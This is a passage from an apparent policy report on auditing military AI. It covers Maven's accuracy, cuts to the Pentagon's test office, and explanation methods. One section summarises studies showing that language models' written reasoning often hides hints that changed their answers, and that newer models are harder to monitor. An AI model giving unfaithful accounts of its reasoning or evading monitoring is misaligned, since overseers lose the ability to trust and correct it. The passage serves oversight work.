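The most commonly cited figure for Maven's accuracy, about 60 percent, comes from Bloomberg reporting of about 2024, so it describes an older version of the system. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects at that rate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The training data came largely from deserts, and the success rate fell in other environments. In an account of the same reporting carried by Nordot, the figures refer to identifying tanks, and Maven's rate fell to 30 percent in snow.

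These numbers are good evidence that performance varied with the environment. However, an overseer can't use them to calculate Maven's precision or how many of its alerts were false, because the two accounts give neither the false-positive rate nor the number of images. It is also unclear whether the system and the analysts worked under the same time limits. An analyst who gets 84 percent right after several minutes and software that gets 60 percent right in a second could both be useful.

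An earlier trial also produced a figure of 60 percent. In 2017, analysts in the Middle East used Maven's first software on video from a small ScanEagle drone. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week and several updates, according to a Defense One report that UAS Vision republished. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives the 80 percent figure but credits Defense One, so it is not independent confirmation.

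The rise to 80 percent shows that developers could improve the software quickly in the field. But if they adjusted it to the same camera and area they then tested it on, some of the improvement may not carry over to others. The public accounts do not describe a test in a new area after the updates.

The 18th Airborne Corps later tested Maven Smart System in its own exercises. Soldiers progressed from basic simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets, according to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In such exercises, the testers know where the targets are, and the people who will use the system take part. But the corps was also helping to develop the software, and practice targets don't behave like an enemy trying to hide.

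No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, told NPR that she had heard a claim that its errors could be reined in "rather well", and that she thought this needed continual testing (Burnett and Kelly, 2026). Maven has probably improved since the 60 percent figure, given the time and money spent on it, but outsiders can't tell by how much or in which conditions.

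Almost all of this evidence comes from people who built, bought or used the system. It may still be accurate, and the 60 percent figure is unflattering, but developers choose the conditions in which they measure their own products. Toh and Ayoub argue that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. They also question whether the Pentagon has access to enough data on proprietary systems to monitor their performance.

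Dutch defense researchers also see a gap between what suppliers promise and what works in operations. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, still treat the real-world performance of target-identification models under "data drift" as an open question. Data drift occurs when live data gradually diverge from the data used to train the model. Their article argues from experience and gives no error rates. Armed forces may have measured these effects in secret, but public measurements from military systems are scarce.

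### The independent test office and its cuts

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the American official best placed to provide independent measurements. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the President to appoint the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The office reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

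The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that operational testing goes beyond checking technical specifications. A supplier could meet a specification of 95 percent sensitivity and still deliver software that overwhelms a unit with false alerts.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Hegseth expected the changes to save over $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support, although the office could ask to restore some of it after 60 days.

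It is unclear how many civilian positions were authorized before the cuts. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter citing GAO's figure of 126 before the memorandum, but GAO's own breakdown by team adds up to only 89. The cut to 30 was therefore about three-quarters by the first figure or two-thirds by the second. The same breakdown lists 45 authorized civilian positions by January 2026.

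GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the best public evidence on the effects, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO they had more programs to cover, sometimes in areas where they lacked expertise. When work stopped on a support contract, the office had trouble getting test data for about two months. It also lost some of its secure workspace, which is a particular problem when testing classified detectors.

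The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO noted that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole decline. Some software never reaches the list. As of February 2026, the list included 15 of the roughly 110 programs using the "middle tier", a faster route for developing and buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier and classified programs.

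Defenders of the cuts can point out that testing takes time, during which troops may go without a useful weapon. In *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that former defense officials accepted that a smaller office could speed up fielding but warned about the loss of independent oversight. The office, DOT&E, wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations".

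The office's last two directors before the cuts disagree with them. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) want the department to combine experienced testers with newer tools so that testing can keep up with software. They are obviously attached to the office they led, but they support rapid software development. Their argument also suits AI, since a model that changes every few weeks requires more testing than a fixed weapon.

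GAO documented a loss of capacity and a greater risk of undetected faults. It did not identify any weapon that failed because of the cuts, and the department may have been right that some of the office's work was redundant. But the memorandum doesn't specify which functions were redundant or how Hegseth calculated the savings. According to the letter that Warren's office published, the department had not given Congress a justification as of May 2026.

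Amy Henninger became director of DOT&E in March 2026, according to the office. On July 30, she restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military access card, which the department issues only after an FBI background check.

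The concern about AI is plausible, because a computer can combine scattered details much faster than a person. But many of these reports had been public for years, and adversaries have probably copied them already. Removing them does less to hinder adversaries than to keep journalists, researchers and small watchdog groups from comparing a new system's results with older ones. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August to demand that the department restore the reports, arguing that the law requires a public version.

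The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 had already required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to BillSponsor, the House's bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, whose senior positions the 2025 changes eliminated. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had still not passed the bill in mid-November, and Democrats, who will lead both chambers in the next Congress, have promised close oversight of the Pentagon.

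### Questions to put to a test report

An overseer without training in statistics can challenge a test report by asking the following questions, which would expose most of the weaknesses above. The program office should be able to answer them from its records.

- Which model version and threshold did the testers use, and does the unit use the same ones today?
- How many real threats did the test contain, and how many different vehicles, places and days did they come from?
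- What were the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and how uncertain is each figure?
- How many false alerts should the unit expect on an ordinary day, and does it have enough analysts to check them?
- In which condition did the detector do worst, and which conditions did the testers leave out?
- Who chose and labelled the test images, and had the supplier seen any of them or others from the same sites?
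- Did an independent team try to fool the detector, and what did the supplier change as a result?
- Did the test office oversee the test, and did anyone waive a testing requirement?
- What has the unit measured since fielding, including threats that the software did not flag?
- What result would make the department restrict or withdraw the detector, and which official would decide?

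## Judging an explanation of a model's output

Testing shows how often a detector is wrong, but an analyst also wants to know why the software flagged a particular truck. Suppliers offer explanations such as a colored overlay on the image, a bar chart of contributing factors or a paragraph of text. Whether an explanation is good enough depends on who needs it.

An operator has to decide whether to trust an alert, perhaps within a minute, so the best explanation points to something they can check, such as a long tube on the back of a truck. An engineer wants to know why the model makes mistakes and will usually compare explanations for many images. If those explanations highlight the truck's shadow in most of the false alarms, the engineer can start by testing whether the model is mistaking shadows for threats.

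An auditor needs to check whether the stated reasons are true. People tend to believe a reason that matches what they would have looked for, so an explanation can satisfy an operator even if it has little to do with how the model reached its score.

### How the main methods work

A heatmap colors the parts of an image that contributed most to a score. Some methods compute it from gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a common one, starts with one of the network's later layers, which contains many small grids. Each grid records how strongly a certain visual pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how sensitive the "launcher" score is to it, adds up the weighted grids, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the photo.

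The software can also cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. In a method called RISE, it covers random patches, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The importance of each spot is the average score from the runs in which it stayed visible. Suppose the model gives a fuel truck a launcher score of 0.83. If the score averages 0.70 when the truck's long tank is visible and 0.30 when it isn't, the tank probably caused most of the false alarm.

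Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internal values, while RISE requires only a copy of the model that the auditor can run. An auditor can therefore use RISE to make a heatmap even if the supplier refuses to hand over the model's weights. A heatmap from either method can show that the part of an image containing a tank supported the model's output, but not whether the model responded to the tank's shape, color or shadow.

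For data that come as a list of features, such as a track's speed and heading, engineers often use Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game fairly among players who had cooperated. In this case, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for the track and its score when no features are known. The formula is:

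φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit that feature *i* receives, and *n* is the number of features. *S* is any group of the other features, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the score when only the features in *S* are known, so the second bracket is the amount that feature *i* adds to the group. The first bracket weights each group so that φᵢ is the average amount that feature *i* adds over all possible orders of revealing the features to the model.

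Suppose a ship's software gives a track a threat score of 0.10 with no features known, 0.30 with only its speed, 0.20 with only its heading and 0.70 with both. The two features can be added in either order.

| Order | Speed adds | Heading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, then heading | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Heading, then speed | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

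The two values sum to 0.60, the rise from 0.10 to 0.70, but they don't show how much of that rise came from speed and heading together. Speed alone adds 0.20 and heading alone adds 0.10. The other 0.30 comes from the combination, and the method splits it equally between them. An operator who sees "speed: 0.35" on a bar chart may blame speed alone, when half of the rise came from the object being both fast and headed toward the ship.

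The result also depends on which values replace the unknown features. A model usually needs a number for every feature, so the software fills in the unknown ones with values from a set of past tracks. If that set contains only slow fishing boats, an ordinary patrol speed will receive a lot of credit, so an auditor should ask which past tracks the supplier used. Twenty features have over a million possible combinations, so the software normally estimates each feature's credit from a sample of them, and two runs can give slightly different charts.

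A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the same track, the explanation might be that the software would have raised no alert if the speed had been 25 knots instead of 38. Anyone with a working copy of the software can check this by entering the altered track. But one alert usually has many counterfactuals, and the software may display only one. If a ten-degree change of heading would also have prevented the alert, an operator who sees only the explanation about speed will not realize how marginal the alert was.

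Software can also show similar past cases, such as the five training images closest to the new photo, along with their labels. It measures closeness by comparing the network's internal values for each image. If these images show fuel trucks mislabelled as launchers, the analyst has good reason to reject the alert. This method requires the training images, which suppliers often withhold. The images may also be close because they share a desert background rather than a type of vehicle.

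A short decision tree needs no separate explanation. It might raise an alert if a track is faster than 30 knots, is heading within 20 degrees of the ship and sends no identification signal. But a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a neural network.

### A design for a submarine periscope

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, shows how several of these methods might work together. In its main example, a submarine on a surveillance mission scans the horizon through its periscope. The software finds three vessels and labels two as civilian. It cannot classify the third, so it draws a red box around that vessel and warns the officer that a wrong choice could endanger either the submarine or civilians.

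The officer clicks a button to see a heatmap for each possible label. The "military" heatmap highlights the front of the boat. The officer zooms in, recognizes a whaling harpoon and concludes that this is a fishing boat. Because the boat is close and still approaching, the officer orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

To show that this was technically feasible, the researchers ran a real classifier on a photo of a whaling ship. Its highest score was 28 percent for "training ship", which they treat as a mostly civilian class, followed by 20 percent for "patrol boat". Heatmaps made with RISE showed that the harpoon had raised the military score and the ship's rigging the civilian one.

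HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB report no tests with users. The screens are mock-ups, and the researchers picked the photo to illustrate the method. The example shows that a heatmap can highlight the right part of a boat, but it doesn't show how often heatmaps do so or whether officers make better decisions with them.

The heatmap only showed the officer where to zoom in. The officer needed the close-up to identify the boat. In another of the paper's scenarios, software guarding a military camp flags a group of people inside the outer security perimeter. A chart shows how much features such as speed and direction contributed to the threat assessment, but the officer doesn't learn that the people are children playing until a camera zooms in. Without a closer view, the officer would have an explanation but might still not know what the software had found.

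The warning in the submarine example appeared because no class had a high score. The researchers suspect that the training data contained no whaling ships, and they present the low scores as a sign that the software can show when its classification is uncertain. But neural networks sometimes give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training data. If the whaler had scored 90 percent for "patrol boat", the officer would not have received the warning and might never have opened the heatmap.

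### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The most direct way to test an explanation is to remove the parts of the input it marks as important and see whether the model's score falls. Suppose a heatmap attributes a launcher score of 0.83 to one tenth of the image. An auditor covers that tenth, and the score drops to 0.31. The auditor then covers random patches of the same size instead, and the score stays near 0.80. This is good evidence that the highlighted area mattered. Without the random patches, the auditor could not rule out that covering any part of the image would lower the score just as much.

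This test is less independent for RISE, which itself builds heatmaps by covering patches. It would be better to remove the object another way, such as by editing the harpoon out of the photo so that the boat still looks natural. The same approach works for a track. If the software attributes an alert mainly to speed, the auditor can replace the speed with a typical value and check that the score falls by more than it does when other features are replaced.

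Another test is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. A heatmap that is supposed to show what the model learned should then change completely. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tried this on several popular methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Grad-CAM passed, but some other methods produced nearly the same picture for a randomized network as for a trained one. They were mostly tracing the edges of objects, which looks convincing because people also pay attention to edges. The test requires access to the weights, so an auditor without it would have to ask the supplier to run the test while they watched.

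*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that works for any kind of explanation. An observer sees the model's output, with or without the explanation, and predicts what the model will do with a slightly different input. A faithful explanation should make these predictions more accurate. For example, someone who has seen the harpoon heatmap should predict a lower military score for the same boat without a harpoon. An auditor could run this test with a few colleagues, a working copy of the model and a set of edited photos.

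Testers should repeat these checks in all the conditions where a force uses the model. According to Lindelauf and Meerveld, the explainability of object detectors depends heavily on the model's design, its training data and where it is used, and often gets worse when the data change. A heatmap method that passed in the desert may therefore fail in snow, where the detector is also likely to make more mistakes.

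A faithful explanation can reveal a bad reason for an output, as the harpoon heatmap did. An engineer can then add whaling ships to the training data, and an auditor can ask what else the model misclassifies as a gun. But an output can be wrong even if its explanation passes these tests. As the Minab strike showed, if software relied on a false record, an accurate explanation of its output would repeat the error.

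### Whether language models give their real reasons

A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces all its text, one word or part of a word at a time. This process does not guarantee that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined its answer. Before the final answer, many recent models also write a passage of reasoning called a "chain of thought", which users may not see.

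Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer by adding a hint to a question. They ask the question, then ask it again with an added line that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether the reasoning of 12 models with public weights acknowledged hints that changed their answers. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best, and larger models were not consistently better.

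How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint also depended on the type of hint. The rate was 79.4 percent when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, and 53.9 percent when it cited the professor. It was lowest, at 35.5 percent, when the hint was a statement that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Intelligence files contain many similar cues, such as a note that a senior officer or the previous shift judged a building to be a depot.

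These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. For the main results, Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge this. When he instead combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6 percent. No person labelled a sample of the cases to check which method was more accurate. The table shows five of the 12 models. Its last two columns come from a simpler keyword count, which compares the reasoning with the final answer.

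| Model | Acknowledged the hint, main method | Acknowledged the hint, rules and panel | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

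Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the main method and first by the other. An overseer should therefore be wary of a supplier that claims its model's reasoning is "95 percent faithful" without saying how it measured this. The measured rate also depends on how the hints are worded. An earlier study, which used less explicit hints, found rates of only 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

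Despite these problems, the gap between the reasoning and the final answer is large enough to matter. Across all 12 models, hint-related words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning passages but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) points out that such words do not show that the reasoning is faithful, because a model can mention a hint that had no effect. But a unit that keeps only the final answers will lose most of the available evidence about what influenced them, so its audit log should include the reasoning text wherever the supplier makes it available.

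*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests are too harsh because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider facts it would otherwise have ignored, and the reasoning might report those facts accurately. The paper's experiments used small models. Its objection is also weaker for an auditor, who would want to know that a line about the previous shift had changed the assessment even if the stated reasons were accurate.

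Some influences on a model's output are also more likely to appear in its written reasoning. If a model can follow a hint only by doing a calculation too long to complete internally, it has to write out the steps, and a reviewer can read them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on 11 models from six families and found that it generally held. A complicated plan should therefore be easier to detect in the reasoning than a simple tendency to agree with a senior officer.

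That protection may weaken as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI also said that Astra could complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. Separately, OpenAI says it monitors all external uses in which Astra operates other tools, as an extra protection against unintended behavior. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than its predecessors but said that its reasoning was still legible. Both companies have agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

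Davies and Bearman propose five things for developers to report:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the full reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a person can read the reasoning
- how faithful it is
- how often harmful behavior escapes the monitoring system
- how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions

They found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports all five, although at least one of them has reported each of the five. Most of the published figures come from the developers' own tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat. The Pentagon could ask for all five in its contracts, and GAO could then request the results as agency records.

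*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls for separate evidence that a model's stated reasoning is faithful and that monitoring it is effective. A monitor may catch a model planning to exceed its orders even if the text leaves out some of what influenced the model. But reasoning that passes every test for dangerous plans could still misstate why the model called a building a depot.

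An auditor can adapt the hint test to a military system by taking 200 old intelligence summaries, adding to each a false line about what the previous shift concluded, and counting how often the assessment changes and how often the explanation mentions the line. The auditor could also ask the model what change to a summary would reverse its assessment, make that change and run the model again. When *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested such counterfactual explanations from older models, two model families were consistently faithful on only one task, judging whether film reviews were positive. Newer models may do better, but the test is easy enough to run on whichever model a unit has.

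Checking whether a stated reason is correct is easier than checking whether it determined the model's output. In a third scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, a chat assistant advises an officer that a vehicle beside a school is not a valid target, and cites the rules that protect children and wounded soldiers. The officer can look up the rules and confirm that they apply. This gives the officer an independent reason to accept the advice, though it doesn't prove that the rules determined the assistant's answer.

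### Whether explanations improve decisions

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a program on explainable AI in 2016. The agency hoped explanations would help troops "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). In a 2021 retrospective, the program's managers reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved users' performance only when a task was difficult enough for users to need them.

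Bansal and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion the same year. They gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as the people themselves, on tasks such as judging product reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

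A newer experiment by the US Army's research laboratory and two universities found much the same with a language model. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Each participant made 20 judgments, either about whether a person earned more than a certain amount or about whether a student passed a course. One group saw only a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three other groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, mildly persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

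The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44, meaning that differences this large would arise by chance about 44 percent of the time if explanations had no effect). But they affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), and people who saw neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than those who saw only predictions. Further analysis suggested that this increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared.

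Explanations can lead people to rely more on an AI without making them more accurate. Suppose analysts initially disagree with the software on 100 alerts, and the software is right on 50 of them and the analysts on the other 50. Without explanations, the analysts correctly switch to the software's answer on 30 alerts and correctly keep their own on 40, so they are right on 70. With explanations, they correctly switch on 40 but correctly keep their own answer on only 30. They are still right on 70, but they now accept 20 of the software's errors instead of 10.

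To detect this, researchers have to record each person's answer before and after that person sees the software's output. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who review alerts about intrusions into drones, uses separate measures for correctly accepting the software's advice and correctly rejecting it. The second measure is particularly important for a targeting system, where a person's main job is to catch the software's mistakes.

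Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring how well people make decisions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that text explanations did not significantly change how accurate people thought an AI was (p = 0.272), but even a significant change would not have shown whether their decisions improved.

These results do not prove that explanations are useless to a military analyst. The participants in the Army laboratory's experiment were not soldiers, and they could not zoom in on a harpoon to check what the AI had told them. Results also vary by task. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival in which explanations improved decisions, and their own earlier finding that people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain a prediction was. A well-calibrated confidence score may therefore help an operator more than a paragraph of reasons,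 and it is easier for an auditor to check.

If a ministry counts explanations as a safeguard, an overseer should ask for an experiment with the analysts who will use them. Half should work with explanations and half without, under realistic time limits, on a set of alerts that includes many wrong ones. If the group with explanations accepts more of the wrong alerts, the ministry should redesign or remove the explanations, even if analysts say they like them.

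### Whether the law requires explanations

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in a Lieber Institute article that commanders need explanations to comply with the law of war. The principle of distinction requires them to use reasonable judgment to tell military targets from civilians. Sullivan argues that this is difficult if they do not know the basis for the software's recommendation, especially when deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting.

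The rule of proportionality requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack. This advantage changes with the course of the war, and Germany's official position is that "no abstract calculations" of it are possible. Sullivan argues that commanders lose control over a judgment the law assigns to them if software does the weighing and nobody can see how. Commanders must also take precautions, including verifying that the target is military. Sullivan considers this hard without knowing what information led to the software's recommendation and how much weight it received.

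Governments have not clearly adopted this view. Sullivan notes that the 2023 American-led declaration on military AI commits states to transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but doesn't mention explainability. NATO kept explainability as a principle when it revised its AI strategy, but set no goals for it. An auditor would therefore have trouble reporting a missing explanation as a violation in itself.

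*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people can use a system responsibly without understanding how it works inside. It compares a good operator to an animal handler, who learns from experience what the animal can do and when to doubt it. Explanations may help the operator learn this but cannot replace experience. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) develops the comparison and separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A weapon that reliably hits vehicles may deserve trust in its performance but not moral trust if it takes no account of civilians nearby.

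Wood and Rebera say that, by default, commanders should not deploy opaque systems, and should do so only if a system clearly improves on the alternatives. One such case is when a commander faces so many threats at once that she can no longer make sound decisions about all of them. Even then, she should first look for a more predictable system or delegate to her staff. Wood and Rebera would not allow a commander to use opaque systems if she lacks the judgment to do so.

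The comparison with dog handlers is weak because a supplier can replace a model between two shifts, while a dog does not change overnight. An operator's experience with the old version may then be misleading. Wood and Rebera observe that developers may retrain models faster than anyone can review them. Their approach is also hard to audit because it relies on commanders to assess their own limits, a process they call "highly subjective". An overseer would find good judgment harder to measure than training records or error rates.

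Much of the disagreement is about what a commander needs to know. The law requires a basis for believing that the target is military, and this can come from evidence other than the software's internal workings. If a detector marks a launcher in a clear, recent image, the analyst can check the image and seek confirmation from other sources. Tested reliability and a trained analyst may be enough, even if nobody can explain why the detector's score was 0.83.

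The case for requiring an explanation is much stronger when people cannot check the output themselves. An analyst who sees only a person's risk score from a system like Lavender has no way to check it. The analyst would need at least a list of the inputs that raised the score, evidence that those inputs did raise it, and access to the underlying records. If the supplier cannot provide this, the force should not treat the score as grounds for an attack.

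Forces can sometimes avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would amount to the model itself. She also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a pump's age or number of past repairs.

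The usual objection to short lists of rules is that they do not work for images. A single pixel means almost nothing, so nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that will find a launcher, and deep networks do far better. Rudin and her colleagues have developed networks whose results are easier to follow because they compare parts of a new image with typical examples from the training data. But people still cannot fully see why such a network rates two image parts as similar.

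Her argument therefore applies more to pump forecasts and alerts based on speed and heading than to satellite images. For those uses, a program office can ask the supplier to build a readable model from the same data and compare the two on the same test. If the opaque model detects no more threats at the same false-alarm rate, the office has little reason to buy it.

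## Auditing maintenance and supply forecasts

A forecast that a pump will fail is easier to check than most alerts, because mechanics can usually see whether the pump fails. An auditor can compare forecasts with outcomes even if nobody can explain the model. But the outcomes depend partly on how the force responded to earlier forecasts, so the auditor needs to account for those responses.

### From a forecast to a repair or a shipment

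Armed forces maintain equipment in three ways. In reactive maintenance, mechanics fix a pump after it breaks. In preventive maintenance, they replace it on a schedule, such as every 1,000 flying hours. In predictive maintenance, they replace it when data on its condition suggest it will fail soon. One aircraft may need all three for different parts, as GAO explained in its 2022 report on predictive maintenance.

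Suppose a model estimates that a pump has a 30 percent chance of failing in its next 50 flying hours. If the maintenance office has set a threshold of 20 percent, the software prompts a mechanic to inspect or replace the pump. The unit takes a new pump from its own store or orders one from a depot.

Demand forecasts cover a whole fleet. If 40 pumps each have a 10 percent chance of failing in the next quarter, the squadron should expect to need about four replacements. Where equipment has no sensors, the software can estimate demand from past orders. A planner then sets a stock level based partly on the manufacturer's delivery time, which GAO says can range from days to years.

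A correct forecast may not lead to a repair if spare parts are unavailable. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker, and that shortages also limited its use on the B-1 bomber. Predictive maintenance can even increase demand for parts at first. Depots overhaul many worn parts for reuse, but a unit replacing a pump that still works requests the new one before it can send in the old one.

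### Why logistics software gets less scrutiny

Public debate on military AI is mostly about weapons and targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover supply forecasts, and orders for spare parts rarely make the news. Wood and colleagues expect AI in mission-support roles such as aerial refueling to raise few ethical or legal problems, and think most concerns will be about whether it works. But they warn that supporting roles carry risks, and a technical failure in logistics can determine which operations a force can carry out.

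The effects of an error in a munitions forecast could last for years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimates that the war with Iran reduced the US stock of Patriot interceptors from 2,200 to fewer than 827, and of THAAD interceptors from 452 to fewer than 278. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported these estimates along with a warning that refilling the stocks could take three years or more. The war, not a forecasting error, caused this decline. But if planners underestimated how many interceptors a war would use, commanders might have to leave some bases undefended, and new orders would arrive too late to help.

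### How many parts to stock

Suppose a depot stocks pumps once a quarter. Each pump it lacks when a squadron needs one costs $90,000, because an aircraft stands idle, and each surplus pump costs $10,000 in storage and tied-up money. The cheapest stock on average is the smallest one that meets all demand in at least this share of quarters:

shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost) = 90,000 ÷ 100,000 = 90%

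If pumps fail independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of needing exactly *k* pumps in a quarter:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here λ is the average demand, e is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! is 1). With an average demand of four, six pumps are enough in 88.9 percent of quarters and seven in 94.9 percent. Six just misses the target, so the depot stocks seven and has a 5 percent risk of running short.

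Considering one pump at a time gives the same answer. A squadron has an 11.1 percent chance of needing the seventh pump, so on average, stocking it saves about $9,960 in shortage costs and adds about $8,890 in surplus costs. An eighth pump would save about $4,600 and add about $9,490.

If the forecast is wrong and demand averages six, the depot has a 26 percent risk of running short with seven pumps. The average cost of shortages rises from about $7,600 a quarter to about $51,000. The depot would need nine pumps to meet its target.

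The 5 percent figure can be too low even when the forecast average is right. Pumps from a faulty batch may fail together, and so may the pumps of a squadron that moves to a dusty base. In a Poisson distribution, the variance, which measures how widely demand is spread, equals the average. If an auditor finds an average of 4 but a variance of 12, the risk is about 14 percent under the negative binomial distribution, a common choice for clustered demand.

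The stock level also depends on how much a shortage costs. In the table, the surplus cost stays at $10,000 and the forecast stays at four pumps.

| Assumed cost of a shortage | Share of quarters to cover | Pumps to stock | Risk of running short if demand averages four | Risk if demand averages six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 75% | 5 | 21% | 55% |
| $90,000 | 90% | 7 | 5% | 26% |
| $990,000 | 99% | 9 | 1% | 8% |

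Someone has to decide what a shortage costs, because failure data cannot show how much an idle aircraft matters. The answer will differ between a training squadron and one that evacuates the wounded. An auditor can question this policy choice without examining the model's internals, by asking who set the cost at $90,000, when, and whether the figure still applies in wartime. If nobody knows, the supplier may have left a default value in place.

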